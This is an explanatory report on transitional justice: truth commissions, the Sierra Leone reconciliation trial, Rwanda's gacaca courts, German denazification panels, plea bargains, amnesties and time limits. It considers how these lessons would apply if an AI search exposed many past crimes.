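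El Salvador's commission, which had three foreign members, named more than 40 people in its report of 15 March 1993. It held the defence minister, General René Emilio Ponce, responsible for the order that led soldiers to murder six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter in 1989. It also named several guerrilla commanders. The commissioners could have sent the names to the courts, as Chile's commission did, but they considered the Salvadoran courts part of the problem and called on the whole Supreme Court to resign. Five days after publication, parliament passed a broad amnesty, which lasted until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016. Ponce and other senior officers left the army within months of the report, but with full honours. A separate vetting body had already recommended removing many officers.

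Chile and El Salvador differed in too many ways for a comparison to show whether naming people provokes an amnesty and withholding names avoids one. Chile's military had already granted itself an amnesty in 1978, so it had less need of a new one. In El Salvador, an earlier amnesty law had excluded anyone the commission might name, which gave the people named an urgent reason to want another. The two countries also had different courts and armies.

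Names are also hard to keep secret. Argentina's commission left the names of the accused out of its 1984 report and gave them to the president, but a magazine soon obtained the list and published more than 1,300 names. After an AI disclosure, the names would probably be public before a commission first met, so it could not withhold them as Chile's did. A commission could then be more useful for checking accusations than for making them. It could report which of the best-known accusations the evidence supported, and clear people whom a search had wrongly flagged. It would have to treat the accused more fairly than El Salvador's commission, which did not let the people it named question the witnesses against them.

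### Effects on democracy and human rights

Researchers disagree about whether truth commissions make a country more democratic or less repressive. Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010) found in *The Justice Balance* that commissions had a negative effect on human rights and democracy on their own, but a positive effect when combined with trials and amnesties. According to Dancy and Sikkink, Sikkink and her co-authors concluded that commissions reduced repression on their own.

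Evidence from the newer TJET database is mixed. The TJET team reported for OpenGlobalRights that truth commissions in new or struggling democracies are associated with declines in violent repression. In countries that had been through civil war, however, trials seemed to lower the probability of renewed conflict but commissions did not. Nalepa's finding that commissions were associated with less corruption also counts in their favour.

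*Transitional Justice and the Problem of Democratic Decline*, by Geoff Dancy and Oskar Thoms, analyses 118 periods of democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2023. Democracies in countries that had used more transitional justice were less likely to collapse, though not less likely to erode, possibly because these countries tended to have stronger electoral and judicial institutions. The study cannot show how much of this is due to truth commissions, because it combines them with other transitional justice measures.

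Differences in definition and method explain part of the disagreement. Payne and Sikkink's joint project at first counted a body as a truth commission only if it produced a report, but later dropped this rule because it excluded cases such as Serbia's failed commission. Either choice is defensible, but leaving out failures makes commissions look better. A review cited by GSDRC found that case studies tend to be more favourable to commissions than statistical studies are, perhaps because scholars have written so much about South Africa.

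The selection problem is particularly bad for truth commissions. Olsen, Payne and colleagues (2010) noted that countries that have had a truth commission tend to have more human rights abuses than countries that have not, but this may only be because countries with more abuses are more likely to set one up.

Coppock and Kaur (2021), in *Qualitative Imputation of Missing Potential Outcomes*, tried to establish how much can be known about the average effect of truth commissions. They listed 63 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008, of which only eight led to a commission that met their strict definition. For each country, they recorded whether authoritarian rule returned within ten years. They also needed to know what would have happened if each country had made the opposite choice about a commission, which nobody can observe.

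Without assumptions about those 63 unknown outcomes, they could calculate only the extremes. On average, a commission would lower the chance of a return to authoritarian rule by 25 percentage points if every unknown outcome were as favourable to commissions as possible, and raise it by 75 points if every one were as unfavourable as possible.

Coppock and Kaur then used case histories to replace some of the unknowns with judgements. For example, they gave South Africa an 80% chance of returning to authoritarian rule without its commission, and judged that Nigeria's commission had probably made no difference. They could make such judgements for 31 countries, which narrowed the range, but it still ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 49. Most of the unknowns concern countries that never had a commission. Many of these stayed democratic, and the worst case assumes that a commission would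 have ended democracy there, so it is not evidence that commissions are dangerous.

For the eight countries that had commissions, Coppock and Kaur estimate an average fall of 15 points. About 10 of those points come from South Africa, where the estimated effect is 80 points, averaged over eight countries. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one judgement about South Africa. Of the 20 country experts who answered their survey, seven fully agreed with Coppock and Kaur about what would have happened and three directly contradicted them.

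### An experiment in Sierra Leone

The effects on individuals are easier to study, because researchers can randomise a small reconciliation programme. The best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war between 1991 and 2002 killed more than 50,000 people. Much of the violence was between people from the same community. A national truth commission heard over 7,000 statements but hardly reached the villages, so in 2007 a Sierra Leonean founded Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") to hold local ceremonies.

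*Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015) reports a randomised trial of these ceremonies, which the researchers published in *Science* the following year. The trial covered 100 groups of up to ten villages that were willing to take part. The researchers paired groups with similar exposure to violence, economic activity and psychological health, then randomly chose one from each pair for the programme and used the other as a comparison. They surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages, according to *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

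Fambul Tok first asked the chiefs for consent. It then trained a committee of local leaders, survivors and former fighters in mediation and trauma healing, and the committee approached victims and perpetrators. After months of preparation, the villages held a two-day bonfire ceremony. Victims described what had happened to them, perpetrators asked for forgiveness, and the villagers prayed and danced. Nobody faced punishment or received money. Afterwards each community got a "peace tree" where people could settle disputes, a women's group and sometimes a communal farm.

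The researchers interviewed people in the first 40 groups 9 and 31 months after the ceremonies, and people in the other 60 after about 18 months. An Ebola epidemic stopped them from completing a third wave.

Relations in the villages improved. People who had suffered in the war became more forgiving. The increase was about 30% of the gap in forgiveness, before the programme, between people who had had a relative killed and those who had not. Trust in former fighters rose by 22% according to J-PAL, but by 9% according to the 2015 draft of the paper. Social networks were 11% stronger, measured by how often other villagers named a person as a friend or someone to ask for help. People also joined more community groups and contributed more to shared facilities. But they did not become more trusting of the community in general, or less inclined to hold former fighters responsible for what they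 had done.

Psychological health deteriorated in the villages with the programme, where 11% of people showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 8% in the other villages. Depression and anxiety also worsened. In the draft, the programme's effects on them were 47% and 37% as large as those associated with having been maimed in the war. J-PAL instead describes these percentages as increases in prevalence. The harm and most of the benefits had not faded after 31 months.

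Cilliers and colleagues think the ceremonies revived painful memories without giving people time to get used to them. Clinical studies have found that a single session of talking through a trauma does not help patients with PTSD and may make them worse. If they are right, a victim can sincerely forgive an attacker and still feel dreadful after recalling the attack. The researchers suggest holding ceremonies sooner after a war, when distress is already high and talking may add less to it, or following them with sustained counselling.

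Counselling would be hard to provide. Casey and Glennerster (2016), in *Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, note that Sierra Leone had one psychiatrist and two trained psychiatric nurses when the war ended. They were nevertheless impressed by what the ceremonies achieved for about $200 per location, since a $5,000 programme of community grants had not changed how people dealt with one another. They doubt that such brief ceremonies would work as well after an ethnic war, which Sierra Leone's was not.

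Villages were randomly assigned to hold ceremonies, so the selection problem does not affect these results. But the trial measured the effect of living in a village with the programme, not of testifying. Only about 40% of the people interviewed in those villages had attended a ceremony, and fewer would have spoken. If the 3-percentage-point rise in PTSD had occurred entirely among those who attended, the rise in that group would have been about 7 points. Cilliers and colleagues warn against such calculations, because those who attended may have affected those who stayed at home. The researchers also found no sign that the effects depended on how much violence a person had experienced, so the harm was apparently not confined to people with the worst memories.

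### Witnesses in Rwanda and South Africa

In *The impacts of peace and conflict resolution interventions on mental health*, García Durán, Singh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies of peace programmes. They found that truth-telling was mostly associated with more distress, while economic support and rehabilitation were more often associated with less. They rated only one study, the Sierra Leone trial, as having a low risk of bias.

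The most influential of the others, *The Trauma of Truth Telling* (Brounéus, 2010), surveyed 1,200 Rwandans about the gacaca courts. Unlike truth commissions, these courts could convict people, but survivors similarly described their experiences in front of the community. The table compares Brounéus's results with those of four other studies covered by the review.

| Sample | Groups compared | Main result |
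|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1,200 adults | People who testified and people who did not | Survivors who testified were 40% more likely to have PTSD and 20% more likely to have depression |
| Rwanda, 755 victims and prisoners | People who took part in gacaca and people who did not, each interviewed twice | PTSD scores rose from 2.4 to 3.3 among victims who took part, and fell from 2.4 to 2.1 among prisoners |
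| Rwanda, 679 adults | People who testified, only attended or stayed away | Survivors who only attended had fewer PTSD symptoms than either of the other groups |
| South Africa, 134 survivors | People who testified in public, gave a private statement or did neither | No significant difference in PTSD, depression or anxiety |
| South Africa, 4,351 adults | People who took part in or followed the commission's work and people who did not | More distress and anger among those who took part or followed it |

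Brounéus allowed for other causes of poor mental health, such as how much trauma people had suffered, and still found more PTSD and depression among witnesses. If truth-telling healed people slowly, those with more experience of it should have been better off, but they were not. However, nobody had measured people's mental health before they testified. If the courts mostly called survivors who had seen the worst, witnesses would have been more distressed even without testifying, and a questionnaire can only partly correct for that.

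The study that interviewed people twice avoids some of this problem because it measured victims' symptoms before and after they took part, and symptoms stayed stable among those who did not take part. Its second interviews came soon after the trials, however, so it may have measured a temporary reaction. The study of 679 adults, conducted two to four years after the last trials, found the most encouraging results. Among survivors, those who testified scored 45.5 on a PTSD scale, and those who only attended scored 33.7. Testifying may be harmful and attending helpful, but it is also possible that healthier people were more willing to attend and that the courts needed testimony from those with the most terrible stories.

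For *Truth-Telling as Talking Cure?* (2008), Brounéus interviewed 16 women who had testified in gacaca, most of them widows who had been raped during the genocide. All faced threats or attacks once gacaca began, and the local authorities did not protect them. None found it healing to testify. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences were, but they suggest that neighbours' reactions may do as much damage as the memories. Some South Africans who testified also received threats, and people in their communities regarded them as traitors.

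The two South African psychiatric studies seem to contradict each other, but neither provides strong evidence. The smaller study compared three groups within a sample of 134 volunteers, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The larger study was nationally representative, but it grouped people who had testified with those who had only followed the hearings on television or radio. It also took place six to eight years after the commission's work, and people who were already distressed or angry may have followed the hearings more closely.

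In 2009 the political scientist David Mendeloff reviewed the evidence on how transitional justice affects victims emotionally. According to GSDRC, he found little evidence that truth commissions either help or harm victims. His review came before the Sierra Leone trial and most of the Rwandan studies. The evidence of harm is now stronger, especially for public ceremonies and courts in small communities. The evidence on national commissions has improved much less.

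Testimony can also help survivors. *Testimony ceremonies in Asia* describes a therapy that two Chilean therapists introduced in 1983, in which survivors of torture tell their story as part of treatment. In a randomised trial with 26 Sri Lankan survivors, the therapy improved their ability to cope with daily life. A Rwandan programme that combined meetings between survivors and perpetrators with therapy, support groups and shared cattle was also associated with fewer trauma symptoms, though there was no comparison group. Both programmes gave people more time and support than a truth commission hearing does.

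### What victims say they value

*Accountability for Atrocities* (Peters and Esala, 2026) reviews 103 studies of individuals and communities. Most people in countries with a violent past want some form of justice, but many later say that trials and commissions changed little in their lives. In Sierra Leone, some survivors called the national truth commission a "provocation" because they told their stories and received nothing. Many had expected peace to bring clinics and schools. Victims in Cape Town at first largely supported South Africa's truth commission and its amnesty, but their support had fallen several years later, partly because they were dissatisfied with how much truth the commission had uncovered.

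South African victims also waited years for compensation. In 2003 the government decided to pay 30,000 rand to each person the commission had recognised as a victim, far less than the commission had recommended. Reparations can pay for medical treatment or school fees, but there is little good evidence on how they affect victims' wellbeing. A Colombian study of 1,139 victims found no difference in quality of life between those who had received different types of aid. All of them had received something, so the study could not compare reparations with no reparations. In another Colombian programme, which helped victims to use their compensation money, average wellbeing rose from 5.1 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale, but there was no comparison group, so the cause of the rise is unknown.

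A stronger study from the Democratic Republic of Congo found that families who received pigs through a loan scheme had less anxiety and fewer PTSD symptoms after 18 months than families who did not. The pigs were development aid, not compensation from the people responsible, so the result shows only that material help can improve mental health after a war. Reparations can also cause resentment. In the Czech Republic, returning property made people more likely to think that truth and justice had been served, but less likely to think that reconciliation had happened.

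Some victims want an apology. Peters and Esala report that people in Ireland saw public apologies as a necessary form of accountability. Others mainly want to find a missing relative, and survivors often name this as one of their most important needs. In Zimbabwe, communities widely regarded the exhumation and reburial of people from mass graves as "putting wrongs right", and in Cyprus the search for the missing helped relations between communities. These findings come mostly from interviews in a few places, so they are better evidence of what people appreciated than of lasting effects.

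An AI disclosure would help with only some of these wishes. It might locate a grave or prove who signed an order, and a family that had searched for 20 years could be grateful. It would not provide money or an apology, and an official who apologises the day after millions have read the evidence may not sound very sincere. Victims might also learn far more than they asked to know.

### Learning painful facts unasked

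Witnesses who testify recall something they already know, usually in front of other people. A disclosure by AI would tell victims something they didn't know. A woman might discover that her brother had known about the abuse she suffered as a child, or that a hospital had concealed why her son died. Although she would not have to speak in public, she would not have chosen to find out.

None of these studies measured the effect of such news. Brounéus and the smaller South African study compared people who had testified with people who had not. Some of the other research also covered listening, but people who go to a hearing know roughly what they will hear about. The Sierra Leone trial comes closest, because many villagers had not attended the ceremony and may have heard about it from others. But much of the violence there had been between neighbours, so many victims probably already knew who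 had attacked them. The trial also combined the reactions of people who had not attended with those of people who had spoken or listened at the bonfire.

Disclosure that victims did not ask for may harm them more than testifying does. García Durán and colleagues note that people cope better with reminders of trauma if they feel in control of them, and suggest that voluntary participation may reduce the harm. A commission can let a witness stop, or warn a family before it publishes a finding, but victims and families have no such protection when a neighbour finds the information in a phone search. The many East Germans who did not read their Stasi files also seem to have thought that not knowing was better for them.

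For other people, not knowing may be the worst part. Relatives of the missing often live for decades without being able to mourn or settle an inheritance, and a painful answer could be a relief. In a Liberian study, people who used an interactive media system about the war and the truth commission became more confident that they could cope with difficulties. However, the groups were not random, and those most affected by the war gained less. The same disclosure could therefore help one victim and harm another, and officials could not reliably tell in advance which of them wanted to know.

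Researchers could get better evidence from an archive with a waiting list. They could measure applicants' mental health when they apply, then compare those who have just read their files with those still waiting. The study would still include only people who had asked to see their files.

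## Trials when there are more offenders than courts can try

Suppose an AI search leaves a country of 10 million adults with 90,000 provable cases, as in the earlier example, and its courts can hold 2,000 extra trials a year. They would need 45 years to finish. The average defendant would wait more than 22 years, and many defendants and victims would die before the trial. If the courts doubled the number of extra trials, they would still need 22 and a half years. To finish in five years, they would have to hold 18,000 extra trials a year.

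Even this assumes that prosecutors know which accusations are true. If the search has also flagged 99,000 innocent people, and only a trial can tell them apart from the guilty, courts will need more than 94 years to try all 189,000 people.

A government in this position can try fewer people, persuade most offenders to plead guilty, or hold much quicker trials. Legal time limits would also rule out many older cases, whether or not the government wanted that.

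### Trying only some of them

If prosecutors took only the most serious 2% of cases, the courts could finish within a year. International tribunals have to be this selective because their trials are expensive. Clark (2012), in *How Rwanda Judged Its Genocide*, puts the cost of the UN tribunal for Rwanda at more than $1 billion for 69 trials in 15 years, or over $14 million a trial.

Selection would leave 88,200 provably guilty people untried, and someone would have to decide who they are. Because all 90,000 are guilty, a government could prosecute only its opponents for years without convicting an innocent person. That would be a scandal even if every trial were fair. A published rule would help, such as one that ranked cases by the harm done and the office held, and broke ties by lottery. An independent prosecutor would also have to apply the rule, free of government control.

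The judges may be compromised too. *Accountability for Nazi Crimes*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes West Germany's efforts to punish Nazi criminals as half-hearted and often ineffective for the first few decades. Historians give several reasons, and one suspicion is that a large proportion of the judges and prosecutors had direct ties to the Nazi regime.

### Plea bargains

In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence, which spares the court a trial. Guilty pleas account for well over 90% of convictions in American federal courts. Defendants accept these bargains because they fear what will happen if they refuse, and a long queue of cases awaiting trial weakens that fear.

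Suppose that everyone tried is convicted and gets ten years in prison, and that the courts will hold these trials for only a decade, enough time for 20,000. If all 90,000 defendants refuse to plead guilty, each has a 22% chance of a trial and so faces an average of 2.2 years in prison. A defendant who cared only about the average would reject any offer longer than that. But if 70,000 plead guilty, the courts can try everyone who is left, and each of them gets the full ten years. Nearly everyone might therefore accept an offer of five years, or nearly everyone might refuse it, depending on what they expect the others to do.

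Prosecutors could avoid this problem by announcing the order of the trials. If they name the 2,000 people the courts will try first, each is certain to face trial otherwise and has good reason to accept five years. Each person who accepts frees a place for someone further down the list. If nine in ten accept, the 90,000 cases need only 9,000 trials, which the courts could finish in four and a half years instead of 45.

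But innocent people would also accept plea offers. An innocent defendant with a 30% chance of being convicted and sentenced to ten years faces three years in prison on average, so an offer of two years may look safer. Guilty pleas also hide mistakes in the search, since nobody tests the evidence in court. A government that relied on them should at least take a random sample of cases to full trial, to learn how often the accusations are wrong.

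### Rwanda's gacaca courts

Rwanda had a larger backlog of cases than the one in the example. By 1998, about 130,000 prisoners were living in space meant for 12,000, and thousands had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Justice Compromised* (2011). The ordinary courts began trying genocide suspects in December 1996 and had judged only 1,292 by early 1998. A government commission estimated that the courts would need about 200 years to finish. The government rejected proposals to bring in foreign judges and instead adapted gacaca, a customary way of settling disputes over matters such as property and inheritance.

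*Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts* (Nyseth Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo, 2014) describes how the new courts worked. Communities elected more than 250,000 judges, who had to be at least 21 and have no criminal record but needed no legal training. Each panel had 19 judges at first and eventually five. There were no prosecutors or defence lawyers, so the judges investigated each case themselves and then tried it in front of the community, usually in one to three days. People had to attend, and some who stayed away were fined.

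The courts sorted crimes into three categories. The table gives the number of cases and the usual sentences for each category. The sentencing figures exclude appeals and people tried in their absence, and the median prison terms exclude life sentences.

| Category | Main crimes | Cases | Found guilty | Usual sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning or leading the genocide, rape, sexual torture | 60,552 | 88% | Prison, with a median of 19 years; 17% received life |
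| 2 | Killing, torture, assault | 577,528 | 63% | Prison, with a median of 15 years; 2% received life |
| 3 | Theft and destruction of property | 1,320,554 | 96% | A fine, with a median of about $11 |

At first the ordinary courts kept all Category 1 cases, but in 2008 parliament transferred many of them to gacaca, including rape cases. Some rape victims felt betrayed, because they had come forward expecting a court that could protect their privacy. The gacaca courts heard these cases behind closed doors, but villagers could guess what a closed hearing was about.

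Confession brought a lighter sentence, especially if it came before the trial. People who confessed to crimes in the first two categories could also serve half their sentence as community service, building houses for survivors or repairing roads. About 29% of sentences in these categories included community service. Many property cases ended without a fine. In more than 100,000 of them, the offender and the victim agreed on compensation and the court only had to approve it.

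The trials began in 2005. The government planned to end them in 2007 but kept extending the deadline, and the courts closed in June 2012 after 1,958,634 cases. Many people were tried more than once, for different crimes or in different places. The number of people tried is uncertain. E-International Relations reports an official count of 1,003,227 and notes that the number convicted remains unclear, while Clark puts the number prosecuted at only 400,000.

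Nyseth Brehm and her co-authors put the total cost at $46–65 million, or about $30 a case. The cost was low largely because the judges were unpaid. Each of the roughly 12,000 courts dealt with about 23 cases a year. At that rate, a country with 90,000 cases could finish them in five years with about 800 courts of five lay judges each, or 4,000 judges in total. This estimate is optimistic because two-thirds of the Rwandan cases concerned property, and many of those were simple.

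### Were the gacaca courts fair?

Human Rights Watch followed more than 350 cases over eight years and found serious faults. Neighbours and even relatives used false accusations to settle private disputes, and some charges seemed designed to silence the government's critics. Unpaid judges took bribes. They could convict on hearsay or weak evidence, and different courts reached opposite verdicts on similar facts. Courts tried some people twice for the same events and convicted some solely because they had been at a roadblock.

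The government had argued that defendants did not need the usual protections, because people who had seen the crimes would expose any false testimony. But witnesses often kept quiet. Anyone who defended a suspect risked being ostracised or prosecuted, and some officials and judges intimidated defence witnesses. Testifying against a suspect also carried risks, including the psychological harm that Brounéus found among survivors.

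The courts were also one-sided. Soldiers of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that ended the genocide and has governed the country since, killed tens of thousands of people between April and August 1994. A 2004 amendment took war crimes away from the gacaca courts, and a national campaign discouraged people from mentioning the Front's killings there. Clark still heard Hutu villagers in remote places debate these killings at length. The judges let them talk but kept no record, for fear that the authorities in the capital would read it.

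Clark, who observed gacaca for nine years, thinks human rights organisations presented the worst cases as typical. Corruption and intimidation were real, in his view, but no more common than one could reasonably expect in a decade of trials in 11,000 places. About a quarter of the cases he counts ended in acquittal, which a mob would hardly have allowed. The courts also helped families to find the bodies of murdered relatives and left a huge archive of testimony. Nyseth Brehm and colleagues similarly consider many of the legal criticisms disproportionate in a country with so many crimes and so few other options. (One of them, Jean-Damascène Gasanabo, worked for a Rwandan government commission.)

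Neither side can say how often the courts convicted innocent people, because Human Rights Watch did not choose its cases at random and Clark gives no count of unfair trials. The appeal records provide only limited evidence, but about 26% of nearly 179,000 appeals ended in acquittal, so the first verdicts were clearly open to doubt.

The ordinary courts almost certainly could not have coped, but this explains only some of the faults. A shortage of lawyers is a good reason to hold trials without them, but not to protect the ruling party's soldiers or let officials frighten witnesses. Clark says that Rwandans also excluded lawyers because of a widespread fear that they would dominate the hearings. Rwanda chose to refuse foreign judges too, although a few hundred of them would probably have made little difference to a million cases.

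Simplified courts could rely less on local knowledge after an AI disclosure than they did in Rwanda. Villagers there often knew who had killed whom, but the neighbours of someone accused of embezzlement usually know nothing about it. Records could reduce the need for testimony from frightened witnesses, but a lay judge can't tell whether a language model has linked a forum account to the right person. The accused would need access to the original records, and each panel would need an expert who did not work for whoever ran the search. These protections would cost much more than $30 a case, though far less than a full trial.

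### Light punishment and support for democracy

Germany held its own mass trials after the Second World War. In the western occupation zones, 545 local panels tried people accused of supporting or serving the Nazi regime. According to *Trying Perpetrators* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2024), the panels had about 22,000 members, drawn from the newly licensed democratic parties, and received about 3.66 million cases. Amnesties and other interruptions ended more than 1.4 million of these cases. The panels exonerated more than 1.2 million people and convicted 931,106. Defendants had to prove their innocence, but they could call witnesses and appeal.

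The panels sent serious offenders to prison or labour camps, and a few faced the death penalty. Most of those convicted were "fellow travellers", who typically paid a fine or lost rank at work. The mix of penalties varied by zone. The Americans were the strictest and made every adult in their zone fill in a questionnaire about their past. The British prosecuted the fewest people, and the French punished a large share of the population lightly.

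An earlier paper, *Democracy and Retribution* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches 2019), used these differences to test how punishment affected public support for democracy. The selection problem is smaller here than in most studies, because the Allies drew the zones for military and diplomatic reasons, with little regard for what Germans wanted. The paper used surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957, each with roughly 1,500 to 2,500 respondents. All three included some form of question about whether Germany should have only one party, and the 1957 survey also covered parliament, strong leaders and a revival of the Nazi party.

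People in regions with more harsh punishments were less supportive of democracy. Where panels had punished more fellow travellers, people were generally more supportive, although this result was statistically significant in only six of eight tests. The researchers allowed for each region's Nazi vote in 1932, its unemployment and its share of refugees from the east. The differences were larger among people who were more likely to have heard how the panels treated others because they read newspapers daily, had many acquaintances or often went bowling. This makes it less likely that unrelated regional differences explain the pattern, but the researchers could compare only about ten regions.

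Capoccia and Pop-Eleches think people support a new regime more if its punishments match their own sense of how guilty the defendants are, so leniency will not always help a new democracy. Most Germans saw the defendants as people like themselves who had followed orders, and in November 1953 only 5% had a wholly favourable opinion of denazification. Light punishment seems proportionate in such conditions. When guilt is certain, however, people may want harsher punishment for a member of their own group, because the crime damages the group's reputation. If an AI search produced clear proof of serious crimes, fining rapists might therefore harm a government more than imprisoning them.

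The study did not survey people about whether the punishments fitted the crimes, so this explanation is an inference. It also did not compare light punishment with no punishment. The regions with more encouraging results were those where panels had convicted many people and fined or demoted them.

The 2024 paper looks at the defendants themselves. In the 1957 survey, 12% of respondents said that they or their families had suffered because of denazification. The paper used age and sex to work out which respondents had probably been defendants. Defendants supported democracy less than the general public did in regions with less fair procedures, but the gap nearly disappeared where procedures were fairer. In fairer procedures, for instance, panels considered individual conduct as well as membership of an organisation, and people could have early punishments revised.

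Defendants were also more hostile to democracy in regions where panels had convicted few people, perhaps because they felt singled out. This suggests a risk in trying only 2,000 people out of 90,000. The defendants could point to the 88,000 who were not tried, and some defendants would be powerful people with many supporters.

### Trials, repression and peace

The West German studies measure opinions. The best cross-national evidence on whether trials reduce abuse by the state comes from *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), which covers 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. The new regime prosecuted officials for earlier human rights abuses after 66 of these transitions, and officials received an amnesty after 41. Both counts include the 28 transitions that had prosecutions and an amnesty.

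Some scholars expect trials to provoke violence by people who fear punishment, as in Argentina's military uprisings. The researchers therefore checked whether governments or armed groups killed more civilians in the year after prosecutions began, and found no sign that they did. In countries with civil wars, amnesties were associated with fewer such killings, but the evidence was weak.

For the longer term, the researchers used the Cingranelli-Richards index of repression, on which a higher score (up to 8) means less abuse. They put a second index, for civil and political rights such as free speech and free elections, on the same scale.

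To deal with the selection problem, they compared each country with itself over time, so that permanent differences between countries could not explain the results. They also grouped countries that had started with similar past abuses, judicial independence and kinds of transition, and whose neighbours were about equally likely to prosecute. Then they weighted the cases so that countries with and without trials resembled each other more closely.

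Ten prosecutions were associated with a rise of about 0.3 points on the scale of abuse, where a higher score means less abuse, and ten guilty verdicts with a rise of about 0.6 points. The outbreak of civil war lowered the score by about 1.4 points. Amnesties had no clear relationship with this kind of abuse, but each was associated with a rise of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights. Dancy and colleagues suggest that trials make officials afraid to order torture, while an amnesty reassures former rulers and so gives the new government less reason to restrict protests and opposition parties.

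A later study found that trials and amnesties did not reinforce each other. If anything, prosecutions reduced repression slightly less in countries with more amnesties. Olsen, Payne and Reiter, who helped write the study, had earlier argued in *The Justice Balance* that combining the two worked best.

Unmeasured factors could still explain the results. The researchers calculated that these would have to account for 450% more of the selection than the measured factors to reduce the effect of prosecutions to zero. That is reassuring only if the measured factors were important, and they did not directly include the strength of the old elite.

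The findings also concern fairly small numbers of trials. The estimate of 0.3 points for every ten prosecutions can't hold for much larger numbers, because 2,000 prosecutions would then add 60 points to a scale that ends at eight. The study supports prosecuting officials for torture and murder, but it can't show what would happen if a country prosecuted tens of thousands of people for fraud.

Earlier research on Latin America had similar results. In 2007, Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling compared the region's human rights records before and after trials, and found no sign that trials had undermined democracy or increased repression. Many of these countries were becoming more democratic anyway, so the comparison can't show that the trials caused the improvement. But it is evidence against the prediction that trials usually end in disaster.

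All of these studies counted trials without measuring whether they were fair. For *Beware of Victor's Justice*, Steinert (2019) asked experts on each country to rate the major trials held after armed conflicts between 1946 and 2006. The experts judged 72% of the trials to be partisan, with strong biases against the opposition. One expert described confessions obtained by torture in Sri Lanka, and another described a show trial in North Yemen. All the partisan trials were in national courts, and 81% of them followed a military victory. Fair trials were more common in rich countries.

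*Trial fairness before impact* (Steinert, 2019) compared 265 periods after conflicts. Trials were associated with longer peace, but mainly because of the partisan ones. The winners apparently used the courts to weaken opponents who might otherwise have started another war. Fair trials also tended to go with peace, but there were too few for a reliable estimate.

This makes it harder to interpret the TJET team's finding that trials are associated with a lower risk of renewed civil war. TJET also counts show trials, so some of the apparent benefit may come from repression. After an AI disclosure, a government could use genuine evidence to repress its opponents, simply by trying them before other offenders.

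People seem to give governments some credit for holding trials. Kitagawa's *Justice as fairness or retribution?* reports a survey experiment in El Salvador, where the courts had recently struck down the old amnesty. The experiment found that a trial for wartime violence improved people's opinion of the state's competence.

### Acts that were legal at the time

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits retroactive punishment. A court may convict people only if national or international law made the act a crime at the time, and it may not give them a heavier sentence than the law then allowed. Without this rule, a new government could criminalise whatever its opponents had done.

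After dictatorships, courts have often avoided the problem of retroactive punishment by finding that the act was already a crime. East German leaders argued that their border guards had shot people lawfully. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of three of these leaders, partly because East Germany's own constitution and laws had protected the right to life. In Rwanda, genocide was already a crime under a treaty the country had joined in 1975, but national law had no penalties for it until 1996. Critics still object that the gacaca courts applied laws retroactively.

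Few of the people exposed by an AI search could rely on the rule against retroactive punishment. One exception might be a German manager whose 1996 email proved that he had bribed a foreign official. Until 1999, German law did not generally forbid companies to pay such bribes, and even let them deduct the bribes from their taxes. The email might ruin the manager's reputation, but he could not be imprisoned for the bribe. The rule would not prevent courts from using AI to find evidence of acts that were already crimes, just as they have convicted people of old murders with DNA tests that did not exist at the time.

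### Time limits

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for prosecuting a crime. The limit is five years for most American federal crimes and for ordinary fraud in Germany. Neither country has a limit for murder, and England has no general limit for serious crimes. Legislators set these deadlines partly because memories fade and evidence disappears, and partly so that people do not have to fear prosecution forever.

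Digital records weaken the first reason, since emails don't fade as memories do. But the evidence that would have cleared someone may still be gone. A payment from 2004 may look like a bribe only because nobody recorded the phone call that explained it.

Parliaments can usually extend a deadline for prosecution that has not yet passed. West Germany did this several times for Nazi murders and abolished the limit for murder in 1979. Reviving an expired case is much harder. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that California could not use a law passed after the deadline to prosecute a man for sexually abusing children decades earlier. In 1992 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a similar law on political crimes under communism. The Czech Constitutional Court decided differently the following year, accepting that the deadline had not been running under communism for crimes the state had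 refused to prosecute for political reasons.

The Czech argument would help in only some of the cases exposed by AI, such as those where the police suppressed a complaint against a minister. For most hidden fraud, nobody prevented a prosecution, because nobody knew about the crime. France has a more useful rule for these cases, under which the deadline for prosecuting a concealed crime runs from its discovery, up to a maximum of 12 years after the crime for medium offences and 30 years for the most serious.

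Time limits could shorten the queue. Suppose that the 90,000 crimes are spread evenly over the past 30 years and all have a limit of five years. Only 15,000 could still lead to a trial, which is seven and a half years' work for the courts. But 3,000 of these would expire every year, and the courts can try only 2,000. Prosecutors can usually prevent a case from expiring by filing charges, so they would have to charge people quickly, perhaps before anyone had checked the evidence properly.

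Once charged, defendants have a right to a trial within a reasonable time, but the last of the 15,000 would wait more than seven years. The other 75,000 would be safe from prosecution under a kind of amnesty that no parliament had debated.

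## Amnesties and bargains for confession

When time limits expire, offenders can no longer be prosecuted, even though no one has chosen to forgive them. A parliament could instead decide openly whom to forgive and what to ask in return.

Nicaragua's blanket amnesty of 1990 pardoned crimes going back to July 1979. Rulers sometimes grant themselves such an amnesty shortly before they lose power. Argentina's junta did so in September 1983, but the elected congress annulled it three months later. Conditional amnesties can require people to do something other than confess, such as hand in their weapons or repay what they took. Mallinder (2018) found that 22% of the amnesties in one dataset gave immunity for international crimes, such as genocide, war crimes and serious human rights violations.

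### Timing and scope

Governments often offer rebels an amnesty to try to end a war. *Deals with the Devil?* (Dancy 2018) tested whether this works, using data on amnesties in internal wars since 1946. Of 297 amnesty laws aimed at ending a civil war, 60% came during the fighting. These amnesties did not make the wars more likely to end, and wars with them tended to last longer. *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, also by Dancy, suggests that rebels see such an offer as a trick or a sign of weakness.

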